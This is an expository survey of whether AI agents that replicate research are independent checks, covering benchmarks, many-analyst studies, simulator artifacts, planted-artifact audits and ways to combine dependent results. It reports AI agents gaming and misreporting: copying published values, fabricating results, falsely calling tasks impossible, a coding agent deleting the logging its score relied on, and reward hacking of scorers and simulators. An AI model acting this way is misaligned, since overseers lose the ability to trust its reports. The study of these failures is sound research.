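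The wording of the reports did not indicate whether they had a common source. Bara replaced the explanations in the reports with standard texts, some similar and some different, and kept the estimates unchanged. A program then grouped reports with similar wording and treated each group as one source. Switching from similar to different texts raised the average number of groups by 1.4. Raising the true number of sources from one to four raised it by only 0.04, which could have been due to chance. The test was deliberately harsh, since real explanations might retain more traces of their sources. But it shows that removing reports with similar wording can discard independent evidence and keep several versions of the same evidence.

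### From test questions to experiments

Most of these studies use short questions with known answers, whereas an AI agent that repeats a scientific experiment makes a long series of decisions about what data to use, how to write the code, what to exclude and how to interpret the result. None of the studies measures how strongly agents' errors are correlated across such a series. The correlation could be lower than for short questions, because a long task gives two agents more opportunities to diverge. It could also be higher, because the agents may share a simulator and a dataset as well as a model, as they did in the methane-storage experiment.

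The coding experiment and Bara's memos are closer to research than the quizzes are, but each covers only one kind of task. Results vary too much between tasks and models to apply a figure from one to another. Across the model pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

These measurements also depend on the answer key. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 27 programs and the one they used for grading might contain the same undetected fault. In that case, they would have counted wrong answers as right and underestimated how often the programs failed together.

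Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. This test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which can't be distinguished from a correct pair of answers without an answer key.

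## AI agents as replicators, and rewards that depend on replication

AI agents can now attempt to repeat whole studies, from reading the paper to running the analysis. Researchers measure how well agents do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On most of these benchmarks, an agent succeeds by getting the published result. This measures competence reasonably well, but an agent gets no credit for discovering that a published result is an artifact.

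### How benchmarks score AI replicators

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) splits 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks. For each task, an agent gets the original dataset, the paper with the relevant results removed, and up to six hours. An easy task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions (the expected answer is 864,268). One of the hardest is to rebuild the core of a program that calculates gravitational forces. An answer is correct if it falls within a margin, set by the paper's authors, of the published value. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%.

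Agents often gave up early, wrongly claiming that a task was impossible or needed too much computing power. They also skipped steps that required specialist knowledge, replaced the paper's method with a simpler one, or wrote programs that ran out of time or memory. When Ye and colleagues left the published values in the paper, some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher by copying them.

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, AutoExperiment, from the code of four machine-learning papers. They removed one or more of 85 functions and had agents rewrite them from the paper's description and run the experiment. An agent passed if its results were within 5% of the original code's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. Across agents, about 69% of first attempts crashed.

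Neither benchmark involves new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) used 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on fresh data. Twenty had held up and 19 had not. For the claims that could be tested with existing public data, the agent first searched the web for a suitable dataset. Whatever it found, it then received the human team's data, ran an analysis and decided whether the claim held up. GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the humans on 30 of the 39 claims, and GPT-5-mini on 19. Agents were worst at finding data. GPT-5 found everything it needed in only 3 of 19 cases. Agents also left out variables, failed to load files and made mistakes when translating code between programming languages.

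These three benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably do much better. By August 2026, Falck, Sabri and colleagues had also trained an agent, Faraday, specifically to replicate papers (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026). They drew 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science, trained Faraday on 242 of them and kept the other 68 for testing. In each task, the agent has an hour to reproduce a figure that the researchers have removed from the paper. Faraday is a small model that directs a much larger coding agent, GPT-5.5. It outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks.

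The other agents sometimes took shortcuts that defeated the purpose of the experiment. One paper tested whether an agent could apply skills it picked up by exploring. The best Claude attempt gave the agent a ready-made library of skills, including ones that solved the test, so the attempt could produce the right figure whether or not the paper's claim was true.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Score for faithfully reproducing an artifact |
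|---|---|---|
| ReplicationBench | The published values, within a margin | Full marks |
| AutoExperiment | The output of the original code, within 5% | Full marks |
| ReplicatorBench | The same verdict as the human replicators | Full marks on the verdict, if the humans reproduced the artifact too |
| Faraday's tasks | The average of five marks from an AI judge | Potentially full marks |

ReplicationBench and AutoExperiment test only whether an agent's result matches the original. If the original code converted a unit wrongly, an agent that made the same mistake would pass and an agent that converted it correctly would fail. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found a small example of this when they had agents reproduce 72 estimates from a published study. The study's table mistakenly printed two stars for statistical significance beside one estimate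 instead of one star. Agents with the original code calculated everything correctly, so they never matched the table on that entry.

ReplicatorBench is a better test of whether an agent can recognize a false claim, because an agent that confirmed everything would be right only about half the time. But the agent is still scored against the human team's verdict and works with that team's data. If the team had reused a flawed questionnaire from the original study, the agent would score well by repeating their mistake.

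Faraday's judge gives separate marks for how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing time, and scientific integrity. An agent that ran a sound experiment and found the claim false could lose all the marks for the first two and get at most 60%, while one that reproduced an artifact by the paper's own method could get 100%. Training on these marks therefore rewards both rigour and getting the published answer. The judge was GPT-5.5, which also wrote code for Faraday, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

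Ye and colleagues accept only known results as correct so that they can measure how well agents carry out a method, separately from whether they can design their own research. To test whether agents can detect artifacts, researchers would need studies known to contain them. Until they run such a test, a high score is evidence that an agent can follow a method, but not that it can tell when the method is misleading.

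### One dataset, many AI analysts

Agents that must match a published number have little freedom to choose a method. When researchers let them choose, agents often reach different conclusions from the same data.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets. The agents tested one hypothesis per dataset, such as that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The prompts ranged from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that encouraged the agent to hunt for an analysis that supported it. The share of agents that accepted the hypothesis differed between these two prompts by 34 percentage points on one dataset and 66 on another. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, and excluding them narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible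 made a modest difference.

In pilot runs, some agents made up their results. Others recalled the published findings about referees from their training and never analysed the data they had been given. An agent that relies on recall in this way will confirm any famous result, whether or not it is true.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that assigning AI agents a belief could alone change the results they reported. Some agents were told they believed that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, others that it strengthens it, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. The final gap was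 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey.

Miao and colleagues also shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still reached opposite conclusions. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports on the real data, so reading a report would seldom reveal the slant.

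Alizadeh and colleagues studied the same immigration question with newer models and got a different result. Giving agents an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The results may have differed because the newer models were less suggestible, or because Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one result out of 100. But when Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%. The estimates hardly changed, but the agent had left out the rule for turning them into a verdict. An operator who asks a second instance to "confirm" a finding may be influencing it in a similar way.

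The method an AI agent chooses can also depend on the model it runs on. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents analyse ten years of trading in one stock-market fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by almost 5%. Of the agents running on Claude Sonnet, 87% used one family of statistics to measure how efficient the market was, while every agent running on Claude Opus used another. In a further test, 34 of 35 agents running on OpenAI's models counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which compared six models, recommends using models from at least two providers for any data analysis.

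All 150 Claude agents also estimated change by fitting a trend line. None used an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study. Gao and Xiao think the wording of the instructions may partly explain this. If the trend line had been misleading, all 150 estimates would have shared the error.

Gao and Xiao then showed each agent the five top-rated reports. The spread of results shrank by 80 to 99% among agents that settled on the same measure, but mostly because the agents imitated the reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In early trials, agents found and copied each other's files until the researchers isolated the agents.

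### An agent paid to find violations of physical law

Varying the analysis does not help if the fault is in the simulator. The first section described an agent that is rewarded for finding anomalies and finds a system that gains energy from nowhere. A simple numerical fault can cause this energy gain.

Suppose the agent simulates a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring. A computer cannot follow the motion continuously, so it advances in small steps of time, each of length h. The simplest way to do this is Euler's method, which uses the current speed to update the position and the current position to update the speed. If the mass and the stiffness of the spring are both 1, then

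x<sub>new</sub> = x + hv

v<sub>new</sub> = v − hx

where x is the distance from the resting point and v the speed. The energy is E = ½(x² + v²). Putting the new values into this formula gives

E<sub>new</sub> = (1 + h²)E

Every step therefore adds energy. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the energy rises by 1% per step and reaches 2.7 times its starting value after ten seconds. The equations of motion conserve energy exactly, so the gain comes only from the computer treating the speed and the force as constant during each step, when both are changing.

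A second instance using the same simulator can vary the experiment and still confirm the finding. Neither x nor v appears in the factor 1 + h², so the weight gains energy at the same rate whatever its starting position and speed. If the instance changes the stiffness k and the mass m, the factor becomes 1 + h²k/m, and the energy grows at a rate of about h × k/m. This looks like a new law of physics, so an agent might announce h as a new constant of nature with a value of 0.1 seconds, when it is only the simulator's time step.

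There are two easy ways to expose the artifact. One is to shorten the time step. The other is to change the method slightly, by using the new speed instead of the old one to update the position:

| Time step | Energy after 10 seconds, Euler's method | Energy at any time, modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2.70 times the start | Within about 5% of the start |
| 0.01 seconds | 1.11 times the start | Within about 0.5% |
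| 0.001 seconds | 1.01 times the start | Within about 0.05% |

The last column assumes the weight starts at rest. A real gain in energy would settle at some nonzero value as the steps got shorter, but this one shrinks towards zero. With the modified method, the energy fluctuates slightly but never builds up.

These checks catch only errors that depend on the time step or the method of integration. A gain caused by a collision bug, as in the first section's example, might pass both checks. Finding that bug would require a simulator with separately written collision code or a calculation by hand.

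Simulated creatures and robots have exploited both kinds of fault. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who use artificial evolution, in which a program randomly changes a population of designs and keeps those that score best. One anecdote is about virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved to swim in the 1990s. His simulator used Euler's method, which was accurate enough for ordinary movement. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which made the method's errors build up and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Others, evolved to jump, touched two of their own corners together in a way that triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air.

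A later team evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps when a robot had fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, which made the steps so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed those cells out with a force that moved the robot along.

Newer systems find similar gaps. AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and improve programs, and keeps those that score well on a scoring program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited a scoring program that checked a condition only at separate points. For example, if a formula must be positive everywhere but is tested at only a finite number of points, a search can find one that is positive at those points and negative in between. Rerunning the check at the same points would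 confirm the false result every time, while checking more points might expose it.

### How a replication requirement changes the search

These programs tried many designs and kept the ones that scored well, and designs that exploited faults in the simulator scored very well. Requiring a replication before giving the reward does not correct this problem and can make it worse.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's experiments involve a faulty part of the simulator, where they always produce an anomaly that always recurs. The other 99% produce an anomaly by chance 5% of the time, and a second instance repeating one of these has a 5% chance of seeing the anomaly again. After each round of training, the agent divides its next experiments between the two kinds in proportion to the reward each has earned. The share of its experiments that involve the fault would then be:

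| Round of training | Reward for any anomaly | Reward only if a second instance confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% |
| After one round | 17% | 80% |
| After two rounds | 80% | 99.9% |

An experiment with the fault earns 20 times as much reward as any other if the operators reward every anomaly, and 400 times as much if they reward only confirmed ones, because the replication requirement removes most of the reward for flukes but none of the reward for the artifact. The operators would reward fewer false findings at first, but they would be training the agent to look for the ones that replication cannot catch.

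The figures are invented, and real training is rarely so abrupt. An agent that never came across the fault could not learn to exploit it. But the same pressure also favours some artifacts over others. A fault that affects every run always brings a reward, while one that appears only with certain random numbers sometimes fails to recur and brings none. The search therefore tends towards the most dependable artifacts, which also look most like laws of nature.

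A real violation of the conservation of energy would also earn the reward, but the agent cannot find one in this simulator. The programmers built it from equations that conserve energy, so any gain in energy must come from a fault. A reward for breaking a law built into a simulator is therefore a reward for finding bugs. This can be useful if the operators treat it as a search for bugs. After Sims fixed the faults in his simulator, his creatures evolved realistic ways to move.

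Fixing faults one at a time may not be enough. In another project from the same collection, physicists used artificial evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their model to prevent this, the program found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

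Experiments on the real world are different because they could find a real anomaly. But the agent would still get the same reward for a replicated artifact as for a discovery, and artifacts are probably much more common.

### Echo or check?

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) argues that science corrects its mistakes because the people who check results are largely independent of those who produce them. If AI agents built on the same model propose, run and verify the experiments, they share blind spots. Jeannot writes that replication by such agents is "not an independent test but an echo". The errors may also last, because developers train new models on published results. A false finding could then influence which hypotheses the next generation of agents considers and how those agents test them.

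The essay offers an argument but no measurements, and it is too generous to human science. Jeannot describes human researchers' errors as largely uncorrelated, but the N-ray observers shared errors, as did the climate modellers and the users of brain-imaging software. Jeannot also lists freedom from confirmation bias among the advantages of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Miao and colleagues. But the warning applies to many current systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 research systems and found that code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. None of the systems built on language models had been shown to check its results during a run against a validated external reference.

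The argument for AI replication is that it takes little time and money. Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human study it imitated took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. These savings make it possible to try far more methods. When Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents with human teams on the immigration question, Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, versus 16 for a human team.

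Gao and Xiao used this capacity to re-examine ten papers from a management journal. One agent listed alternative ways to do each analysis, another rejected the invalid ones, a third ran a selection of the rest, and a fourth checked the code. The median cost was $56 per paper. The agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers, so an ordinary rerun would have revealed no problems. But in seven of the papers, fewer than a third of the valid alternatives supported the published conclusion, and in two papers none did. This test was strict, because an alternative counted as support only if its result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the published one. In most of the papers, the alternatives usually gave a result in the same direction.

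The checking agents also found five errors in other agents' work that were serious enough to make the results untrustworthy, and about 40 other major ones. One agent had set up a placebo test, which should show no effect, in a way that let the real effect leak into it. The checking agent noticed this before the human reviewers did. So an agent can catch mistakes that another agent made, at least when it has the job of looking for them.

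AI replication is still not a good check on errors that come from what the agents share. Gao and Xiao's alternatives mostly started from data the original authors had supplied, and an invented dataset like Surgisphere's could have passed many of them. The low cost of AI replication helps with shared faults only if operators use it to run replications that change what the agents share.

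## How independence between AI replicators can be established

### Provenance records

Operators need to know what two AI replicators share before they can change it. A provenance record lists everything that went into a result: the dataset and its version, the code and software libraries, the tools, the base model, and any earlier reports the replicator read. If two replicators' records list the same simulator, operators know that a bug in it could have produced both results.

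Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, describes a team of AI agents that analyse X-ray data from a satellite and cannot report a number without such a record. A program accepts a number in their reports only if it appears in the recorded output of an approved tool or in the original request, or if the agent gives its location in a published paper. This makes it much harder for an agent to invent results, but Zhou points out that the check establishes where a number came from, "not its correctness".

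Six of Zhou's runs measured the polarization of X-rays from Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star. Three runs used the usual models, and three used weaker models in the main roles, some of them from other companies. All six found lower polarization than the published figures. A related project traced the same gap to how the analysis weighted individual X-ray detections. Zhou's runs all had the same data and started with the same tools, so their agreement could not reveal that the weighting caused the gap. Records would have shown that the runs shared tools, but not that the weighting mattered.

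Records can therefore prove that two results are dependent, but not that they are independent. One reason Bara gives is that sources that are separate in the records may have a common cause that nobody recorded. For example, two datasets may sample the same unusual population, or two sensors may pick up the same noise from their surroundings.

Records can also be false. If operators reward independent confirmation more highly, an agent gains by leaving a report it has read out of its record. Zhou cites an experiment in which researchers scored a self-modifying coding agent on how rarely its model pretended to have used a tool. The agent removed the logging code that the score depended on, got a perfect score, and went on pretending. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping the checks where agents can't alter them, as Zhou does.

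Finally, a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are also a source. Two instances given no documents in common may still draw on the same published result from training. Even a model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it or add to it using what it learned in training. Bara's memos avoided this problem because the companies were invented, and the model could not infer their revenue from their names. Researchers can seldom use invented subjects to study real questions, so they should assume that two instances of one model share a source, even when their files are completely different.

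### An audit with planted artifacts

Operators can measure dependence by giving two replicators studies that contain known artifacts. Suppose they prepare 40 studies, each with a planted artifact such as a wrongly converted unit, a mislabelled column or a simulator that adds energy. Replicators A and B repeat all 40 without seeing each other's work, and each wrongly accepts 8 results, or 20%.

If their errors were independent, B would accept about 20% of the 8 artifacts that A accepted, which is 1.6. In this audit they both accept 6:

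| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| A rejects | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

B also accepts 75% of the artifacts that A wrongly accepts. Requiring both to accept a result cuts false acceptance from 20% to 15% (6 of 40). If their errors were independent, the rate would have fallen to 4%.

Suppose also that each replicator accepts 90% of real effects, independently of the other. A's acceptance multiplies the odds that a result is real rather than an artifact like the planted ones by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. B's acceptance multiplies them by only 0.9/0.75, or 1.2.

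An overlap of 6 or more would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 such audits, so the two replicators are clearly dependent. The degree of dependence is much less certain, because the 75% comes from only 8 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 41% to 93%. B's acceptance would multiply the odds by a useful 2.2 if the true figure were 41%, but would be worthless if it were 93%. The operators would need about 72 artifacts that fooled A, and so about 360 planted artifacts in all, to narrow the interval to about 10 percentage points either side.

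The audit should also include real effects, since a replicator that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Zhou planted 65 defects in analysis tools, and automatic checks and an AI code reviewer together stopped 64 of them. But the reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect, mostly because it judged their tests incomplete. Many of the weaknesses it cited were real, but a replicator this strict would reject many discoveries.

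Planting good artifacts is difficult. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) recommends planting errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong, such as a formula applied outside the conditions in which it holds. An agent cannot find these just by checking the arithmetic. The paper also warns that a study may already contain a real error, and that an automatic scorer will count it as a false alarm if an agent reports it.

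For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, after an earlier set had proved too easy. The best of eleven AI systems found 71 errors, and all eleven together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and notes that publishing them ends their usefulness as a test.

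An audit of two different models also needs to compare two runs of the same model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that two models found different problems in the same code, but warns against attributing this to differences between the models. Neither model had reviewed the code twice, so their findings might have differed because of ordinary variation between runs.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews by the same model with pairs by different models, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. When the same model did both reviews, both found 52 to 62% of the errors that either one found. When different models did the reviews, this overlap was 37 to 46%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude.

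Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors, which was not significantly worse than the mixed pair. The mixed pair's result may therefore reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than a benefit of using different models. Both reviewers in the mixed pair also missed the same 65 errors, when about 54 would be expected if their misses were independent. A program decided whether each review had found an error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so all of these figures are approximate.

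Litvak and Song tested models that read finished work. An agent that repeats an experiment might notice more faults, because it handles the data itself, or fewer, because it is busy getting the experiment to run. An audit of replicators should therefore have them run the faulty studies, not just read about them.

### Which differences remove which errors

If an audit shows that two replicators are too dependent, operators can change what they share. The table ranks the options by how much each one usually removes, starting with the most:

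| Change | What it removes | What the two studies still share |
|---|---|---|
| Another physical measurement | The instrument, the dataset and usually much of the code | Background assumptions, constants from the same reference, and the model that interprets the results |
| New data from the same kind of instrument | Wrong entries and flukes in the original dataset | The instrument's design, the assumptions, the code and the model |
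| Code written without sight of the original | Bugs peculiar to the original program | The data, common software libraries, and parts of the problem that mislead most programmers |
| Another model family | Some of the first model's mistaken beliefs and habits | The data and tools, and errors that both models learned in training |
| A new prompt or random seed | Some chance variation in what the model writes | Everything that can cause a reproducible artifact |

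The ranking is a guide for operators who do not know where a fault might be. If they suspect a particular part, they should replace it, whatever its rank. In a simulation, the equivalent of another physical measurement is a simulator with physics code written separately by other people, or an experiment on the real system.

A new random seed does little to make a replication independent. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the seed affects which one it picks. If the model has learned something false, the wrong answer is probable under every seed. If the wrong answer has a probability of 95%, three fresh runs would all give it 86% of the time.

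*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and eight from Claude Sonnet. In four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Claude cases, three new answers to the same question all repeated the error. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the extra runs found no additional errors. Longer reasoning does not solve the problem either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that models made fewer errors when they reasoned at length, but the remaining errors were more concentrated on the same wrong answers.

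Taking a majority vote among runs can even lower a model's score. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that voting reduced one model's score on a test of checking altered mathematical solutions from 76% to 32%, because it reinforced a mistake the model usually made.

Changing the prompt can make replications more independent than changing the seed does, because it may lead an agent to choose a different analysis. But it does not correct a wrong entry in the dataset or a bug in the simulator.

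Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, compared several of these changes. Small language models had to approve or reject actions on simulated computer systems, such as restarting a job or changing who had access to a file. They relied on records of the system's state, which were often out of date, so an unsafe action could look safe. An action went ahead only if two checks approved it:

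| What differs between the two checks | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 74.2% |
| The model family | 62.9% |
| The source of the records | 33.3% |
| Both the model family and the source | 22.9% |

A single check approved 75.0% of unsafe actions, and repeating it with a new seed made almost no difference. Checking against a new source of records helped most when the usual records were outdated and the new ones were not. In those cases, two different models approved 82% of unsafe actions when both read the usual records, but 7% when one read the new source. When every source was outdated, changing both the model and the source still left 41% of unsafe actions approved.

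The experiment supports ranking new data above a new model, but it favoured that result because most of the faults were in the data. A new model can matter more when the fault is in the reasoning. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), AI agents tried to prove an open mathematical conjecture. On three of twelve occasions, a Gemini model approved a faulty proof that a GPT model rejected.

A different model can also seem to help just because it is stricter. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, one model rejected 12% of safe actions when it read the usual records, and the other 31%. Some of the reduction in unsafe approvals probably came from this strictness rather than from independence.

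Better data also do not help a replicator that cannot use them. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with questions about financial tables. One model rejected every answer. The other approved 17% of wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read a correct one.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls model diversity "a control whose effect must be measured", which is a good reason to rerun the audit after changing the model.

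### Blind tests and tests that separate explanations

Operators can also look for the artifact directly, without two independent replicators. At Nancy, Wood secretly removed the prism that was supposed to produce the effect. A similar test is easier with AI agents, because a fresh instance has no memory of earlier trials. Operators prepare versions of the study with and without the supposed cause, and give each version to several new instances without saying which it is. If the instances report the effect equally often in both versions, the supposed cause is not responsible.

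*Phantom Evidence* (2026) measures the strength of this kind of evidence with a ratio:

Λ = P(positive result if the claim is true) / P(positive result if the claim is false)

In its example, a system picks the right answer from 100 options 90% of the time. If it picks that answer only 1% of the time without the cause, the ratio is 90. But if the answer leaks and the system still picks it 50% of the time without the cause, the ratio is only 1.8.

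The version without the cause has to go through the whole analysis, including the step where an agent decides which results to report. Otherwise the test will miss errors that arise in that step.

*CONFIRM* (2026) uses 150 deliberately flawed claims to test an AI system that analyses brain scans. For some of them, the researchers randomly shuffled the patients' diagnoses, so any difference between the groups was noise and the system should not have reported one. *When AI Does Science* (2025) checked three hypotheses about radiation biology from an AI system called Kosmos, partly by comparing the genes it had chosen with random sets of genes. One hypothesis was well supported, one was plausible but unproven, and one was false. But these checks used the same datasets as Kosmos, so they could have missed an error in the data.

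A test that removes the supposed cause works only if it leaves the suspected artifact in place. Shuffling can remove both. Suppose a hospital scanned all its patients on one machine and all its healthy volunteers on another. A difference between the machines would look like an effect of the disease. Shuffling the diagnoses would also break their link with the machines, so the difference would disappear and the system would pass the test. Similarly, if an agent claims that collisions create energy, a simulation without collisions will show no energy gain whether the cause is a law of physics or a bug in the collision code.

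When that isn't possible, operators can look for a measurement that would give different results for the artifact and the real effect, as measuring at a different frequency did for the BICEP2 signal. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes such a test for AI systems that do machine-learning research. The researchers randomly corrupted 20 or 30% of the labels used for scoring. Nobody can predict random corruption, so an honest result should score no higher than about 80 or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had seen the answers or had not used the data properly.

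Several runs reported scores between 97% and 100%. The researchers also found systems that had tested themselves on only part of the data, or on new data they had generated, without reporting this in their papers. Even a single score above the limit is a clear warning, but runs that score below it could still contain other errors, so a lower score is only weak reassurance.

### Combining results that may be dependent

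If some dependence remains, operators have to decide how much weight to give the replicators' agreement. Bara recommends counting every result in full if the errors are known to be independent, and discounting the results if the dependence is known. The effective-number formula calculates this discount for equally precise results, but the measured correlation may be unreliable. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies and found an average error correlation of 0.43 with one way of scoring the answers and 0.21 with another. By the formula, the six models were equivalent to 1.9 independent models with the first scoring method and 2.9 with the second.

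If the dependence is unknown, Bara recommends a conservative method such as covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. Suppose two replicators estimate the same quantity as 10 and 12, each with a standard error of 2. The average is 11. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the average is

2² × (1 + ρ) / 2

The standard error is 1.4 if the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 2 if they are identical (ρ = 1). An operator who does not know ρ can report 11 ± 2, because the standard error cannot exceed 2.

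Covariance intersection applies this idea more generally. If the two estimates have variances V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub>, the combined variance V is given by

1/V = w/V<sub>1</sub> + (1 − w)/V<sub>2</sub>

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The usual formula for independent results adds the two precisions, 1/V<sub>1</sub> and 1/V<sub>2</sub>. This one takes a weighted average of them, so two estimates of a single quantity can never be more precise together than the better one is alone. The method is more useful when each study estimates several quantities and is precise about different ones.

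Covariance intersection does not correct error estimates that are too small. If two laboratories shared a scale that reads 2 grams high, and each allowed only for its random error of 1 gram, covariance intersection would still understate the error in their combined result. Each laboratory would first have to widen its error estimate to allow for a possible fault in the scale.

A similar rule applies to yes-or-no results. If two replicators accept artifacts at rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the rate F at which both accept the same artifact must lie within limits that Gorbett and colleagues take from classical probability theory:

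max(0, p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> − 1) ≤ F ≤ min(p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>)

For the two replicators in the audit, the estimate depends on what the operators know:

| What the operators know | Artifacts that both replicators accept |
|---|---|
| The errors are independent | 4% |
| The audit found 6 shared errors in 40 studies | About 15% |
| Only that each replicator accepts 20% | Anywhere from 0 to 20% |

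A cautious operator without an audit should assume 20%, and so give the second replicator no credit for catching artifacts. This assumption wastes evidence if the replicators are independent, but it is a sensible starting point for two instances of the same model working with the same data.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

The main objection to planted-artifact audits is that they cover only the errors someone thought to plant. Two replicators could do well on an audit full of wrong units and mislabelled columns and still share a weakness nobody had considered. If Litvak had altered sentences but never deleted any, the benchmark would not have revealed that every system missed the same omissions.

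Zheng and colleagues found that a safety check that works on familiar faults may not work as well on new ones. They tuned a system to keep unsafe actions to 5% of tasks, leaving out one of five types of fault each time, and then tested it on the type they had left out. The rate rose to 16% and 26% for two of the types. It stayed below 5% for the other three, but for one of these the system no longer completed any tasks without human help.

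One reply is that two studies need to be independent only with respect to explanations that could still account for the result, which are the ones Schupbach wants a new test to rule out. For example, the South Pole telescopes and the Planck satellite relied on much of the same physics but still distinguished dust from gravitational waves. Operators can therefore list the remaining explanations and check that, for each one, at least one study would have come out differently if that explanation were true.

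This answer works well for ordinary claims made with well-understood instruments. It is weaker for very surprising claims, because an unlisted fault may be more likely than the claim itself. Suppose replicators have ruled out every listed explanation, but there was initially a 1% chance of an unlisted fault that would produce the same results. A claim with a starting probability of 30% could then reach about 97%, but a claimed violation of energy conservation with a starting probability of 0.1% could reach only about 9%.

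To make such a claim convincing, operators have to reduce that 1%. Measurements that have very little in common can help, as Matarese and McCoy argue. Operators can also improve the audit by having people who did not build the replicators plant the artifacts, using both bugs found in similar software and bugs they invent. Leaving out one type of artifact at a time, as Zheng and colleagues did, would show how far the results apply to unfamiliar faults. Whenever a reported anomaly turns out to be an artifact, operators can add its cause to the next audit.
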